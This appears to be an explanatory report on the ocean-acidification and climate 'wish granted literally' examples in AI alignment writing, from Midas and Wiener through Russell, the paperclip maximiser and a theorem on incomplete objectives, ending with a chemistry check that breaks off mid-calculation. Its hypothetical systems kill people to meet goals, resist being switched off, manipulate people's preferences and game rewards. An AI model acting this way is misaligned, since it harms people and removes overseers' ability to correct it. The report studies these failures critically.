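# Climate and ocean-acidification fixes as examples in writing about AI alignment

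## Stories of wishes granted to the letter, before 2019

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) tell a short story about a machine that reverses ocean acidification but uses up oxygen that people need in the process. In a similar story about the climate, a machine told to lower carbon dioxide or stop global warming removes people because they cause the emissions.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), better known by its main title, *Human Compatible*, contains the ocean example. Its author, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a climate example in a newspaper the same year. Ocean acidification is a real problem in which seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and its pH falls. The examples use imaginary machines to explain alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Their plot was already old by 2019,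 since people had told stories about wishes granted exactly as worded for thousands of years, and had told such stories about computers for about sixty years.

### What the terms mean

An *objective* is whatever someone sets a machine to achieve. It can be a goal, such as winning a game, or a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, which engineers call an objective function. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article about whether states have a duty to regulate AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden quote Alan Blackwell's description of this function as "effectively a master specification" by which the system will choose its actions.

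The objective matters because the field's definition of intelligence doesn't include whether the objective is good. Russell writes that, from the very beginning, AI researchers have called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By this definition, a machine could become more intelligent without limit and only get better at doing the wrong thing.

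A *misspecified objective* leaves out or misstates something that the people who wrote it care about. Most misspecified objectives do little damage because the machines that have them can't do much. The environmental examples therefore involve a *superintelligent system*, which the mathematician I. J. Good gave the usual definition of in 1965: a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The system in these stories is superintelligent mainly so that its plan will work, since a failed attempt to repair the oceans would teach readers nothing about badly worded requests.

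The two examples involve different kinds of harm. In the ocean example, the harm is a by-product of the plan, or *side-effect harm*. In the climate example, the machine reaches its goal by harming people, or *harm as the means*. If everyone had oxygen tanks, the ocean plan would still succeed, because it doesn't depend on anyone suffocating. If everyone escaped the climate machine and went on burning fuel, its plan would fail. So only the climate machine has a reason to go after survivors. That makes the climate example more frightening, and also easier to mistake for a story about a machine that hates people.

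### A king, a broom and a monkey's paw

Midas, a king in Greek mythology, asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and he got his wish. In Russell's telling, he discovered too late that "everything" included his food, his drink and his family, and he died in misery and starvation. Russell used the name *King Midas problem* for getting exactly what one asked for when the request was incomplete. Nobody cheats Midas in this version, and the gift works as he requested. The harm is a side effect, since the gold would have been just as good if he had found some other way to eat.

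In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves a boy to fill the water butt. To avoid the work, the boy uses a half-remembered incantation to make the broom fetch water, which it does promptly and well. When the butt overflows, he doesn't know the words to stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when his master comes home and says them.

The apprentice never said how much water he wanted, and he couldn't call the broom off. If he had asked for only enough to fill the butt, he would have needed no stopping charm, and if he had known the charm, his vague order would have led to nothing worse than a wet floor. An incomplete request does serious damage when nobody can take it back in time. This part of the story interested the first scientist to make much of it in connection with computers.

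### Wiener on the purpose we put into a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective. The paper, published in *Science* in May 1960, was adapted from a lecture he gave to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago the previous December. As evidence, Wiener cited checkers programs that learned from their own past games and could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People who had played against these programs found their tactics original. Wiener concluded that the programs had already escaped, in a modest way, from their makers' complete control.

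He argues that much of the danger lies in speed. We can in principle understand anything a machine does, he allows, but we may take much longer to understand it than the machine takes to act, and criticism after the event is useless. Near the start of the article, he illustrates this with a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. He returns to the point after discussing games, adding that the apprentice might have drowned while still looking up the charm in his master's library. He also gives a more mundane and more convincing example, in which somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

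The bottle factory is a very clear example of a misspecified objective. The owner wanted profit but asked for output, and more output meant more profit only until the warehouse filled up.

Wiener was more worried about war. He thought engineers would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine needs experience to learn from, but enough real nuclear war to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would therefore have to learn from a war game, with rules that define winning. He warned that if those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

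Wiener draws from these cases a warning that later writers on AI quote. It applies to machines that we can't efficiently interfere with once they have started. If we use one, he writes, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell credits Wiener with having identified, by 1960, that it is impossible to state true human purposes correctly and completely, but Wiener doesn't claim this in the article. He says that incomplete communication about a purpose will bring unsatisfactory results, and that the results become dangerous when the action is too fast to stop and impossible to undo.

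Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, just after his death. Crichton, in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review in the Harvard student newspaper, traced the book to lectures Wiener had given at Yale and in Paris in 1962. Its main example is W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", which the 1960 article had mentioned more briefly. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the son's factory comes to tell the parents that their son has died in an accident there, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish him back, something knocks at the door in the night, and they use the last wish to send it away.

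Wiener writes that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". If you don't add that you want the money without losing your son, you will get the money whether he lives or dies. He expected learning machines to be literal-minded in much the same way. A machine set to win a war game will do so, he writes, even by exterminating your own side, unless you included survival in the definition of victory.

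Wiener's gloss treats the son's death as something the paw is indifferent to, like Midas's dinner turning to gold. Jacobs's plot is nastier, because the £200 is paid only as compensation for the death. The story predates computers, yet it already has harm as the means of granting a wish. Wiener doesn't draw this distinction, and he didn't need it for his purpose, because the missing condition is the same either way.

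The book also explains why bad wishes do so little damage in ordinary life. Wiener says we usually get what we want by stages, and at each stage we can compare what we have with what we expected and turn back if necessary. We can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. He also has limited faith in "failsafe" devices. If you know that a pump may burst, you can design it to leak instead, but this works only for dangers that somebody has already recognised, and he thinks a remote danger of human extinction might go unrecognised until it had arrived. He argues that weak technology has so far protected people from their own half-formed purposes, and that better technology will require them to work out in advance, and in detail, what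 they want.

### Prime numbers, paperclips and the end of suffering

None of Wiener's machines is superintelligent, and he aimed his warnings at generals and factory owners. In the next generation of examples, the machine is far more powerful and usually has a more benign task.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, once imagined a program whose only task was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The program might find that it needed more computing power and take over the resources of the whole Earth to build it. The example was meant to show that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to seize resources. A forum post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces the passage in which Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes Minsky's idea, without giving a date for it. The passage also mentions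 a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who suggested that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society.

The same textbook passage describes a related problem that the wish stories don't cover. If engineers in 1800 had built a very powerful AI and given it the prevailing morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. The engineers would have believed they had left nothing out. Their mistake would have been to fix the AI's objective permanently while people's views kept changing.

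The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known example in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, had mentioned the idea on a mailing list that March. An AI has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it turns everything within reach into paperclips or machines for making them. Bostrom later explained that people would not survive because they might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. People are both in the way and raw material, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either side-effect harm or harm as the means. Bostrom meant to show that a superintelligent system with a trivial goal and no regard for human life would be lethal even without malice, and he doesn't expect anybody to build this particular machine.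 Druzin and colleagues, who retell the story, describe it and others like it as "cartoon stories" that make their point by exaggeration, which seems a fair description and not a serious objection.

A third example, about suffering, is the closest forerunner of the climate example. Druzin and colleagues quote it from a 2016 printing of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Suppose that designers want an AI to minimise human suffering, which they define as an amount that adds up over time. Because people will find a way to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible: "no humans, no suffering". Russell and Norvig use the case to show how hard it is to specify the right quantity for a machine to maximise, even when the aim is kind.

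Let S(t) be the amount of suffering in the world in year t. The machine's task is to make the total S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + … as small as it can. S(t) is greater than zero while anybody is alive and zero when nobody is. Each year in which people are alive therefore adds to the total, so the sooner people vanish, the smaller the total is.

The climate example replaces suffering with emissions, calculated as the number of people multiplied by emissions per person. With no people, the total is zero. The analogy is slightly imperfect, though, because the suffering argument assumes that suffering per person can never reach zero. Emissions per person can fall a very long way if people change how they produce energy, and if they reached zero, a world of eight billion people would meet the goal as well as an empty one. For the climate goal to lead to people's deaths, the storyteller has to assume something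 more, for instance that the machine must act quickly or that removing people is easier than replacing power stations.

### Films in which somebody judges humanity

Films had meanwhile made audiences familiar with a different but superficially similar plot. In *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer VIKI follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. VIKI infers from them a higher duty to protect the human race from itself, and takes control of society through the household robots. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2008), an alien, Klaatu, arrives to save the planet from the people who are ruining it. He begins to wipe them out, but relents when he sees that they can change. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the hero Tony Stark wants an AI that will bring peace, but the result, Ultron, decides that humanity stands in the way.

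Klaatu is the clearest case of a character who reaches a verdict from evidence rather than following a badly worded instruction. People can appeal against his verdict by behaving better. In the ocean example, people would run out of oxygen just as fast however well they behaved, because the machine does not judge them. To prevent the harm, somebody would have to change the request or keep the power to stop the machine.

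VIKI and Ultron fall between these extremes. Each starts from an instruction that people wrote and arrives at a judgment about people. Other fiction stays closer to the wish stories. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) think nothing ill of people, but they have orders to serve them and guard them from harm, so they stop every human activity in which somebody might get hurt. In the film *Singularity* (2017), the supercomputer Kronos has instructions to end all wars and sets about killing everybody because people cause wars. The climate example follows the same reasoning, with emissions in place of wars.

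The climate example often turns into a judgment of humanity. A storyteller who says that people cause the problem can easily go on to say that people *are* the problem, a plot audiences already know from films.

### An environmental goal

Fiction featured machines that kill people for environmental reasons well before 2019. In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos decides it must exterminate humankind to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. In the television series *The 100*, which began in 2014, an AI starts a nuclear war to save the planet from overpopulation. Archos passes judgment on humanity, while the AI in *The 100* is closer to the climate example, except that it tries to reduce the number of people instead of carbon dioxide.

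It is uncertain who first used the climate example itself, in which people ask an AI to lower carbon dioxide or stop warming and it does so by removing the people. Russell's version dates from 2019, but he had been speaking publicly about superintelligent machines since a talk at a London art gallery in November 2013, and the passage on suffering was in his textbook by 2016 at the latest. Replacing suffering with carbon dioxide or warming is a simple change, so an earlier version in a lecture, interview or forum post would not be surprising.

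Russell's ocean example has a forerunner in which a green project also causes a disaster that nobody intends. In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". You probably don't step on ants out of spite, he said, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, too bad for the ants. Hawking's builder is human, while in Russell's example a machine runs the project and people are in the ants' position.

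## Russell's ocean and climate examples of 2019 and the argument behind them

The ocean example takes up four sentences in chapter 5 of *Human Compatible*, the last of which is "Oops." In that chapter, Russell asks why making AI better might be a bad thing. He has already set aside a ban on general-purpose AI, because he thinks governments and companies are unlikely to give up a technology he values at thousands of trillions of dollars. He also thinks a ban would be hard to define, since progress comes from ideas on whiteboards that nobody can list in advance, often from people working on something harmless such as game playing or travel planning. He therefore has to work out what would actually go wrong.

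Russell's diagnosis is the King Midas problem. Like Wiener, he thinks weak technology has so far protected people from it. He believes this protection is rapidly running out, and in the next few pages he imagines what could follow.

### From advertising revenue to the oceans

Russell's one real case is social media. Companies design the algorithms that choose what users see to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that an algorithm can do this better by changing people until they are easier to predict than by offering them things they like, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He lists a resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. These are large effects to attribute to a ranking formula, and it is easy to think of other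 causes, but the examples that follow don't depend on this claim.

Russell expects some readers to object that maximising advertising revenue was an ignoble aim and that a better one would avoid the trouble. He therefore imagines giving a future superintelligent system the noble aim of finding a cure for cancer, ideally as quickly as possible because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everyone, which is the fastest way to find a cure.

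In Russell's ocean example, somebody asks a machine to counter the rapid acidification caused by higher levels of carbon dioxide. The machine develops a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, and an extremely fast reaction between the ocean and the atmosphere restores the oceans' pH. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people asphyxiate "slowly and painfully". The argument requires only some plan that repairs the oceans while harming something people need, so it can stand even if chemists doubt that this reaction exists.

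Russell tells these two stories one after the other as if they were the same, but the cancer machine needs the tumours to test its compounds on. The harm is therefore the means in the cancer story, unlike in the ocean example. The cancer request also demanded speed, whereas nobody told the ocean machine to hurry, and the word "rapid" describes only the acidification. Readers have to assume the urgency themselves, which matters because a machine with a century to work might find that a gentle plan did the job as well as a drastic one.

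Russell admits that scenarios like these are "unsubtle". He also worries about losses of control that nobody notices, which he describes with a phrase from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a character warns that bondage to machines will creep up on people silently. His modern example is the opening of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a superintelligent machine gradually takes economic and political control of the world, almost undetected. He doesn't expect anybody to give a machine the objective of taking over the world. He thinks the objective is more likely to be profit or engagement, or something apparently benign such as higher scores on surveys of user happiness, or lower energy use.

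The last of these leads to the subtlest example in the book. Russell points out that there are two ways to change what people do. One is to change their circumstances, by offering them money, threatening them with a gun or starving them, which is expensive and rather hard for a computer. The other is to change what they want and expect, which is much easier for a machine that interacts with people for hours every day, controls what information they see and provides much of their entertainment. Such a machine might cut energy consumption by persuading people to have fewer children. It would eventually and unintentionally achieve the goal of anti-natalist philosophers who want to rid the natural world of humanity's harmful effects.

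The example in which a machine persuades people to have fewer children is the most believable of Russell's, and it is very nearly a climate example already. Fewer people use less energy, so the machine reaches its goal by shrinking the population, although nobody dies early and perhaps nobody notices. The example's weakness is that this plan makes sense only if the objective covers many decades. A baby who isn't born this year would have used very little energy this year, so a machine with an annual target would do better to insulate houses.

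### A climate control system in the *New York Times*

In October 2019, Russell gave a harsher version in an opinion article for the *New York Times*. He asks what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". The example is a single rhetorical question, which he does not develop further.

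Much of the article is about what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people build machines, give them objectives and let them go. He finds the same model outside AI. Engineers design autopilots to minimise deviations from level flight, retailers choose store locations to maximise shareholder return, and governments make policy to speed up economic growth. His AI climate system follows the same model but is far more powerful. It could harm people without hating them, because they keep raising the number it is meant to lower. Russell distinguishes this problem from the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people.

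Russell made another complaint about the standard model in a piece for Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. He objected that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the objective as something that comes from outside. When a machine does something terrible, researchers can then call its decisions excellent and blame the objective, but Russell wrote, "If I behaved that way, you'd say it was my fault."

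In the newspaper example, the machine removes people in order to lower carbon dioxide, while in the ocean example their loss is a by-product. The difference would matter to an engineer trying to repair the objective. If she gave human lives a very slight weight in the ocean machine's objective, it would hand out oxygen tanks, provided they were cheap. With the same weight, the climate machine would still have a reason to get rid of everyone who burned fuel. She would have to make lives count for more than the machine gained by removing people, or find it an easier way to lower carbon dioxide.

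Russell doesn't say how the population gets to zero. Most readers will picture killing, but the population would also reach zero if people stopped having children, which is an extreme version of the book's energy example. He also doesn't explain why the plan would work. Without people, no more fuel would be burned, but the carbon dioxide already in the air wouldn't disappear with them, and the system's job was to restore the old concentration. It would probably still need a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and if that worked well enough, it might have no reason to remove the people.

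Both examples also assume that nobody stops the machine, although Russell's victims suffocate slowly and somebody would surely notice. In both the book and the article, he argues that a machine will fail at any goal if somebody switches it off first, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will try to prevent that. His example in the book is a machine that has to fetch coffee, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the article he compares relying on the off switch to expecting to play better moves than a superhuman chess program. That comparison is fair if the machine understands people and power supplies as well as the program understands chess, but it is much less convincing if the machine knows a great deal about seawater and very little about people. The examples therefore need a system with broad abilities. Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reply that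 a machine that capable would also know what people had meant.

### What happens to a variable nobody mentions

Russell's examples share what he describes in the book as one of the most common ways for a fixed objective to go wrong. Someone leaves something they care about out of the objective, and the machine's best solution often sets that thing to an extreme value.

Russell had made this argument more precisely five years earlier, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He called this essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

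The objective in the ocean example covers only the acidity of seawater. It leaves out an enormous number of other variables, including oxygen in the air, so lowering the oxygen level doesn't count against a plan. If using some oxygen speeds up the repair, using more will probably speed it up further, and nothing in the objective limits how much the machine uses.

Russell wrote the 2014 comment in response to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), also published on Edge. Lanier, a computer scientist, thought that talk about dangerous AI distracts people from the devices that actually do harm. He argued that if somebody can print cheap drones that kill people, it makes no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directs them. By this reasoning, the danger in the ocean example is the catalyst, and a chemical that can strip a quarter of the oxygen from the air would be alarming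 in anybody's hands. But Lanier's terrorists would know what they were releasing, whereas somebody in Russell's story releases the catalyst because it looks like a success, which it is by the only measure in the objective.

The book gives a more everyday example of the same pattern, in which each correction moves the bad behaviour to something you still haven't mentioned. You tell a self-driving car to take you to the airport as fast as possible, and it reaches 180 miles an hour, so you go to prison. If you then tell it to keep to the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and may push other cars aside at the terminal to gain a few seconds.

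Russell accepts that enough corrections eventually make a self-driving car drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Driving is a simple task with local effects, and engineers can find most of the failures in simulators or during millions of miles of testing with a professional driver ready to take over. He writes that there are no simulators and no second attempts for a superintelligent system that can affect the whole planet. The claim about simulators is a little too strong, because scientists do simulate the oceans and the atmosphere. A good simulation would reveal the missing oxygen, but only if someone thought to look for it, and people would have to think of what to look for in every plan the machine might come up with.

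Russell qualified his 2014 claim with the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety, calls the claim "not immediately obvious". According to the post, it is likely to be true when the machine has to make some of its named variables as large or as small as possible. A machine that has to hold a variable at an ordinary value can also be dangerous, though it looks safer. Because the world is uncertain, such a machine can improve its score by making the variable steadier than it would naturally be.

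Suppose a machine's score is −(v − 15)², which is highest when the quantity v is 15. If v is 14 half the time and 16 the other half, its average is 15, but the machine scores −1 every time. It would score 0 if it kept v at 15 permanently, so it has an incentive to take control of whatever makes v vary.

This is relevant to the newspaper example because the climate system has a target to hit. That target, the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide, is an ordinary value that the air stayed close to for thousands of years. But even after restoring it, the system would have a reason to remove anything that might disturb that level, which would obviously include billions of people with access to coal.

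### The ocean example with numbers

Russell's only figure for the ocean example is the loss of a quarter of the oxygen, so the other figures here are made up. Suppose the machine controls only the dose of catalyst, x, which can be any number above 0 and up to 10. A dose of x restores the oceans in 10/x years and uses up 2.5x per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen.

| Dose (x) | Years to restore the oceans | Oxygen lost |
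|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 5 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 25% |

If the objective is simply to finish as soon as possible, the machine minimises 10/x. This falls as x rises, so the best dose is the largest one, x = 10, which removes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Raising the dose from 5 to 10 saves one year but removes an eighth of the oxygen, which most people would think a terrible trade. The loss doesn't affect the machine's choice because oxygen isn't part of its objective.

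Now suppose the engineers worry about side effects and add a rule that no fish may be harmed. Assume that fish can tolerate any dose up to 10. (Real fish might well suffer, because some of the dissolved oxygen they breathe comes from the air.) Every dose then obeys the rule, so the best dose is still 10. The engineers could add any number of other rules, to protect coral, whales and fishing boats for example, but if the catalyst harmed none of these, the best dose would still be 10 and a quarter of the oxygen would still be lost.

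A penalty on lost oxygen does change the answer. Let each percentage point of oxygen lost count as much as w years of delay. The machine now minimises

10/x + 2.5wx

A bigger dose reduces the delay but increases the penalty, and the total is smallest when x = 2/√w. If w is 1, the best dose is 2, so the repair takes five years and uses up 5 per cent of the oxygen. If w is 4, the best dose is 1, which takes ten years and uses up 2.5 per cent.

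The penalty lowers the dose only if it is large enough. If w is 0.04 or less, the formula gives a dose of 10 or more, so the machine stays at the maximum. An engineer who included oxygen in the objective, but thought one per cent of the world's supply was worth two weeks' delay, would still lose a quarter of it. A fixed limit on oxygen loss avoids this problem, but the machine will use the whole allowance. If the limit is 5 per cent, it chooses a dose of 2 and loses exactly 5 per cent, much as Russell's car stays at the speed limit.

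The penalty also protects nothing except oxygen. Imagine a second catalyst that restores the oceans in one year and leaves the oxygen alone, but poisons the drinking water. With w at 1, the original catalyst's best dose has a total of 10, from five years' delay and a penalty of 5. The new catalyst has a lower total, 1, so the machine switches to it and poisons the water.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

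One can design a toy example to give any answer. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) tried to find out how general the pattern is. They worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs at Berkeley, and their paper first appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, which are all the things that people care about. Each attribute is a number, and people's overall welfare rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so not every combination is possible, and at the limit people can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People tell a robot about only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on those for as long as it can.

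If the robot settles in some final state, every attribute that people failed to mention must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute further and using the freed resources for one that counts, so it wouldn't have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that it may not be bad, since the minimum may be quite acceptable.

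Their main theorem is that, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot will eventually bring welfare down to that level or below if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete objective in the model, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The theorem requires that, for any chosen level of welfare, the set of possible states at least that good be *compact*. Here this means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

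The condition can fail in a world with only two attributes, a and b, where welfare is a + b and limited resources keep a + b from exceeding 10. A robot that maximises a will push b down for ever, but each unit of b it gives up allows one more unit of a, so welfare can stay at 10 throughout. Leaving b out of the robot's objective does no harm, because people are always happy to swap one for the other. Oxygen is different, since no improvement in the oceans would make up for having nothing to breathe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given some technical assumptions, the condition holds whenever the benefit of each further unit of resources put into an attribute shrinks steadily towards zero. That seems true of most things people want.

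Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Welfare rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. They found that this happened whichever two attributes the designers picked.

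The best possible site scores 5 on each of four attributes, for a total of 20. A system that counts only two of them will put everything into those two and get each to about 7.1, for a total of roughly 14. The early rise is worrying because someone who tested the system briefly would conclude that the objective was good.

The published NeurIPS (2020) assessment was mostly favourable, but it recorded doubts about whether the results applied to current systems and complaints that the theorem's conditions were hard to interpret. One reviewer summed up the theorem as saying, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. This undersells the theorem because it leaves out why the agent would go to the bad part. In the model, it goes there because everything people value competes for the same resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume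 this competition, and proving that healthy seawater competes with breathable air would require chemistry.

An objective can also fail when nothing is missing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about objectives that reward a step towards the goal as if it were part of the goal. In its main example, an agent that reaches the real goal gets a large reward but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at the intermediate step, it gets only a twentieth as much, but gets it repeatedly. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore stay there. By the same logic, an ocean machine with a small bonus for manufacturing catalyst might keep manufacturing it and never treat the sea.

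### When leaving something out does no harm

People leave almost everything out of almost every request, and usually nothing terrible happens. Often even the worst value of something they left out is tolerable. If the maximum dose in the toy case used up only 0.01% of the oxygen, the machine would still choose it, but nobody would notice. In other cases, the plan may not affect what people left out, as with the fish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this second possibility by making every attribute draw on the same resources, which is one reason their theorem is so bleak.

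Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete objective can be safe if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement for people. The ocean machine would have to restore the pH and put back any oxygen it used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that such a robot is hard to build, because the list of things to leave alone is presumably very long and nobody knows everything on it.

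They also consider letting people change the objective at regular intervals, but this isn't enough by itself. A sufficiently perverse robot could immediately destroy a huge amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off before it acts. So they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted things only where this helps its score. People can then ask it to improve whatever would benefit them most for the resources it takes, let it make a small change, and revise the request before the change becomes large. Each round leaves them better off. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes fixed during each round, the process leads to the best possible state.

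Such revision resembles Russell's own remedy, a machine that remains unsure what people want. Revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. Wiener had a similar worry in 1960 about machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere.

In the toy case, a dose of 10 uses up about 2 per cent of the oxygen in the first month, assuming a steady loss. Engineers who measured the air every month would discover their mistake at that point, and they could add oxygen to the objective and ask for a smaller dose. These changes would help only if they could remove the first dose from the sea.

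## Whether the ocean example holds up as chemistry

Russell doesn't name the reaction in the ocean example, and it is hard to find one that would both restore the oceans' pH and use up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Restoring the pH would take far less oxygen than that, and losing a quarter wouldn't suffocate most people. There doesn't seem to be any published criticism of the example on these grounds. The calculations here are rough ones made for this report, not by Russell or his critics, and combine published quantities with textbook chemistry.

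### How carbon dioxide lowers the sea's pH

Chemists measure acidity by the concentration of hydrogen ions (H⁺). The pH scale runs backwards and in powers of ten, so a fall of one unit means ten times as many of these ions. Carbon dioxide adds some by reacting with seawater, as the University of Plymouth's *What is ocean acidification?* explains:

CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ H⁺ + HCO₃⁻

The other product, HCO₃⁻, is bicarbonate. Most of the new hydrogen ions soon combine with carbonate ions (CO₃²⁻) already in the water to form more bicarbonate, which keeps the pH from falling very far. RealClimate, a website written by climate scientists, describes carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and carbonate as the buffer system that regulates the pH of seawater. This buffering uses up carbonate, which corals and some plankton need for their shells and skeletons. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate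 research, the loss of carbonate also makes the oceans less efficient at absorbing carbon dioxide.

The pH of surface seawater has fallen from about 8.2 before the Industrial Revolution to about 8.1 now. The pH scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 0.1 means the water contains roughly 26 per cent more hydrogen ions (10^0.1 is about 1.26). "Acidification" describes the direction of the change. The University of Plymouth expects the seas to stay alkaline, with a pH above the neutral value of 7.

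The double arrow means that the reaction can run either way. Removing carbon dioxide from the water makes hydrogen ions and bicarbonate recombine to replace it, which raises the pH. Adding alkalinity, meaning substances that neutralise acid, also raises the pH. Rocks already supply some. *Earth 2020*, a book about how the planet has changed, describes how rain containing carbon dioxide reacts with rocks on land and frees minerals that regulate the pH of the sea. But this process is slow, and the change in pH is expected to last for thousands of years, according to RealClimate.

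Engineers hope to speed things up by grinding the rock first. In 2024 a company called Vesta spread 8,200 tonnes of crushed olivine, a green mineral, in the sea off North Carolina. In its pure magnesium form, olivine reacts like this:

Mg₂SiO₄ + 4CO₂ + 4H₂O → 2Mg²⁺ + 4HCO₃⁻ + H₄SiO₄

Neither of these reactions involves oxygen gas (O₂), so a machine could repair the oceans by removing carbon dioxide or adding rock without reducing the oxygen people breathe.

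### What a catalyst could do

A catalyst can't change a reaction's direction or where it settles. This is a problem for Russell's story about a very rapid reaction between ocean and atmosphere, because carbon dioxide is now moving, on balance, from the air into the sea. A catalyst that sped up this exchange would make the water more acidic. One that helped olivine dissolve would reduce the acidity somewhat, and Russell's machine might be able to invent it, but it wouldn't use up the oxygen in the atmosphere.

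Most of the reactions that do use oxygen make acidification worse. Burning coal turns oxygen into carbon dioxide, and the scientist James Lovelock described people as the catalyst of that reaction, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' review of his book *A Rough Ride to the Future*. Rotting plankton also uses oxygen and releases carbon dioxide. By the ratios in Redfield (1958), 138 molecules of oxygen turn the carbon in plankton into 106 molecules of carbon dioxide.

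So a machine built only to remove oxygen would have many ways to do it. *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres* (Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling, 2015) estimates that the Earth's crust contains enough organic carbon to react with up to 1.3 × 10²¹ moles of oxygen, 35 times as much as the air and oceans hold. (A mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules.) But the reaction would again produce carbon dioxide.

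Certain metals can be an exception. Magnesium left in seawater reacts mainly with the water itself, giving off hydrogen and using little oxygen. But in some batteries that run on seawater, the overall reaction does use oxygen:

2Mg + O₂ + 2H₂O → 2Mg²⁺ + 4OH⁻

This reaction uses oxygen, and its hydroxide ions (OH⁻) raise the pH by neutralising acid. It is probably the closest ordinary chemistry comes to what Russell describes.

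### How much oxygen the job would take

Krissansen-Totton and colleagues estimate that the air and oceans hold 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen, nearly all of it in the air. The machine in Russell's story uses a quarter of that, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ moles. The oceans have taken up roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ moles of carbon dioxide from human activity, so the machine uses about 600 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide whose effect it has to undo.

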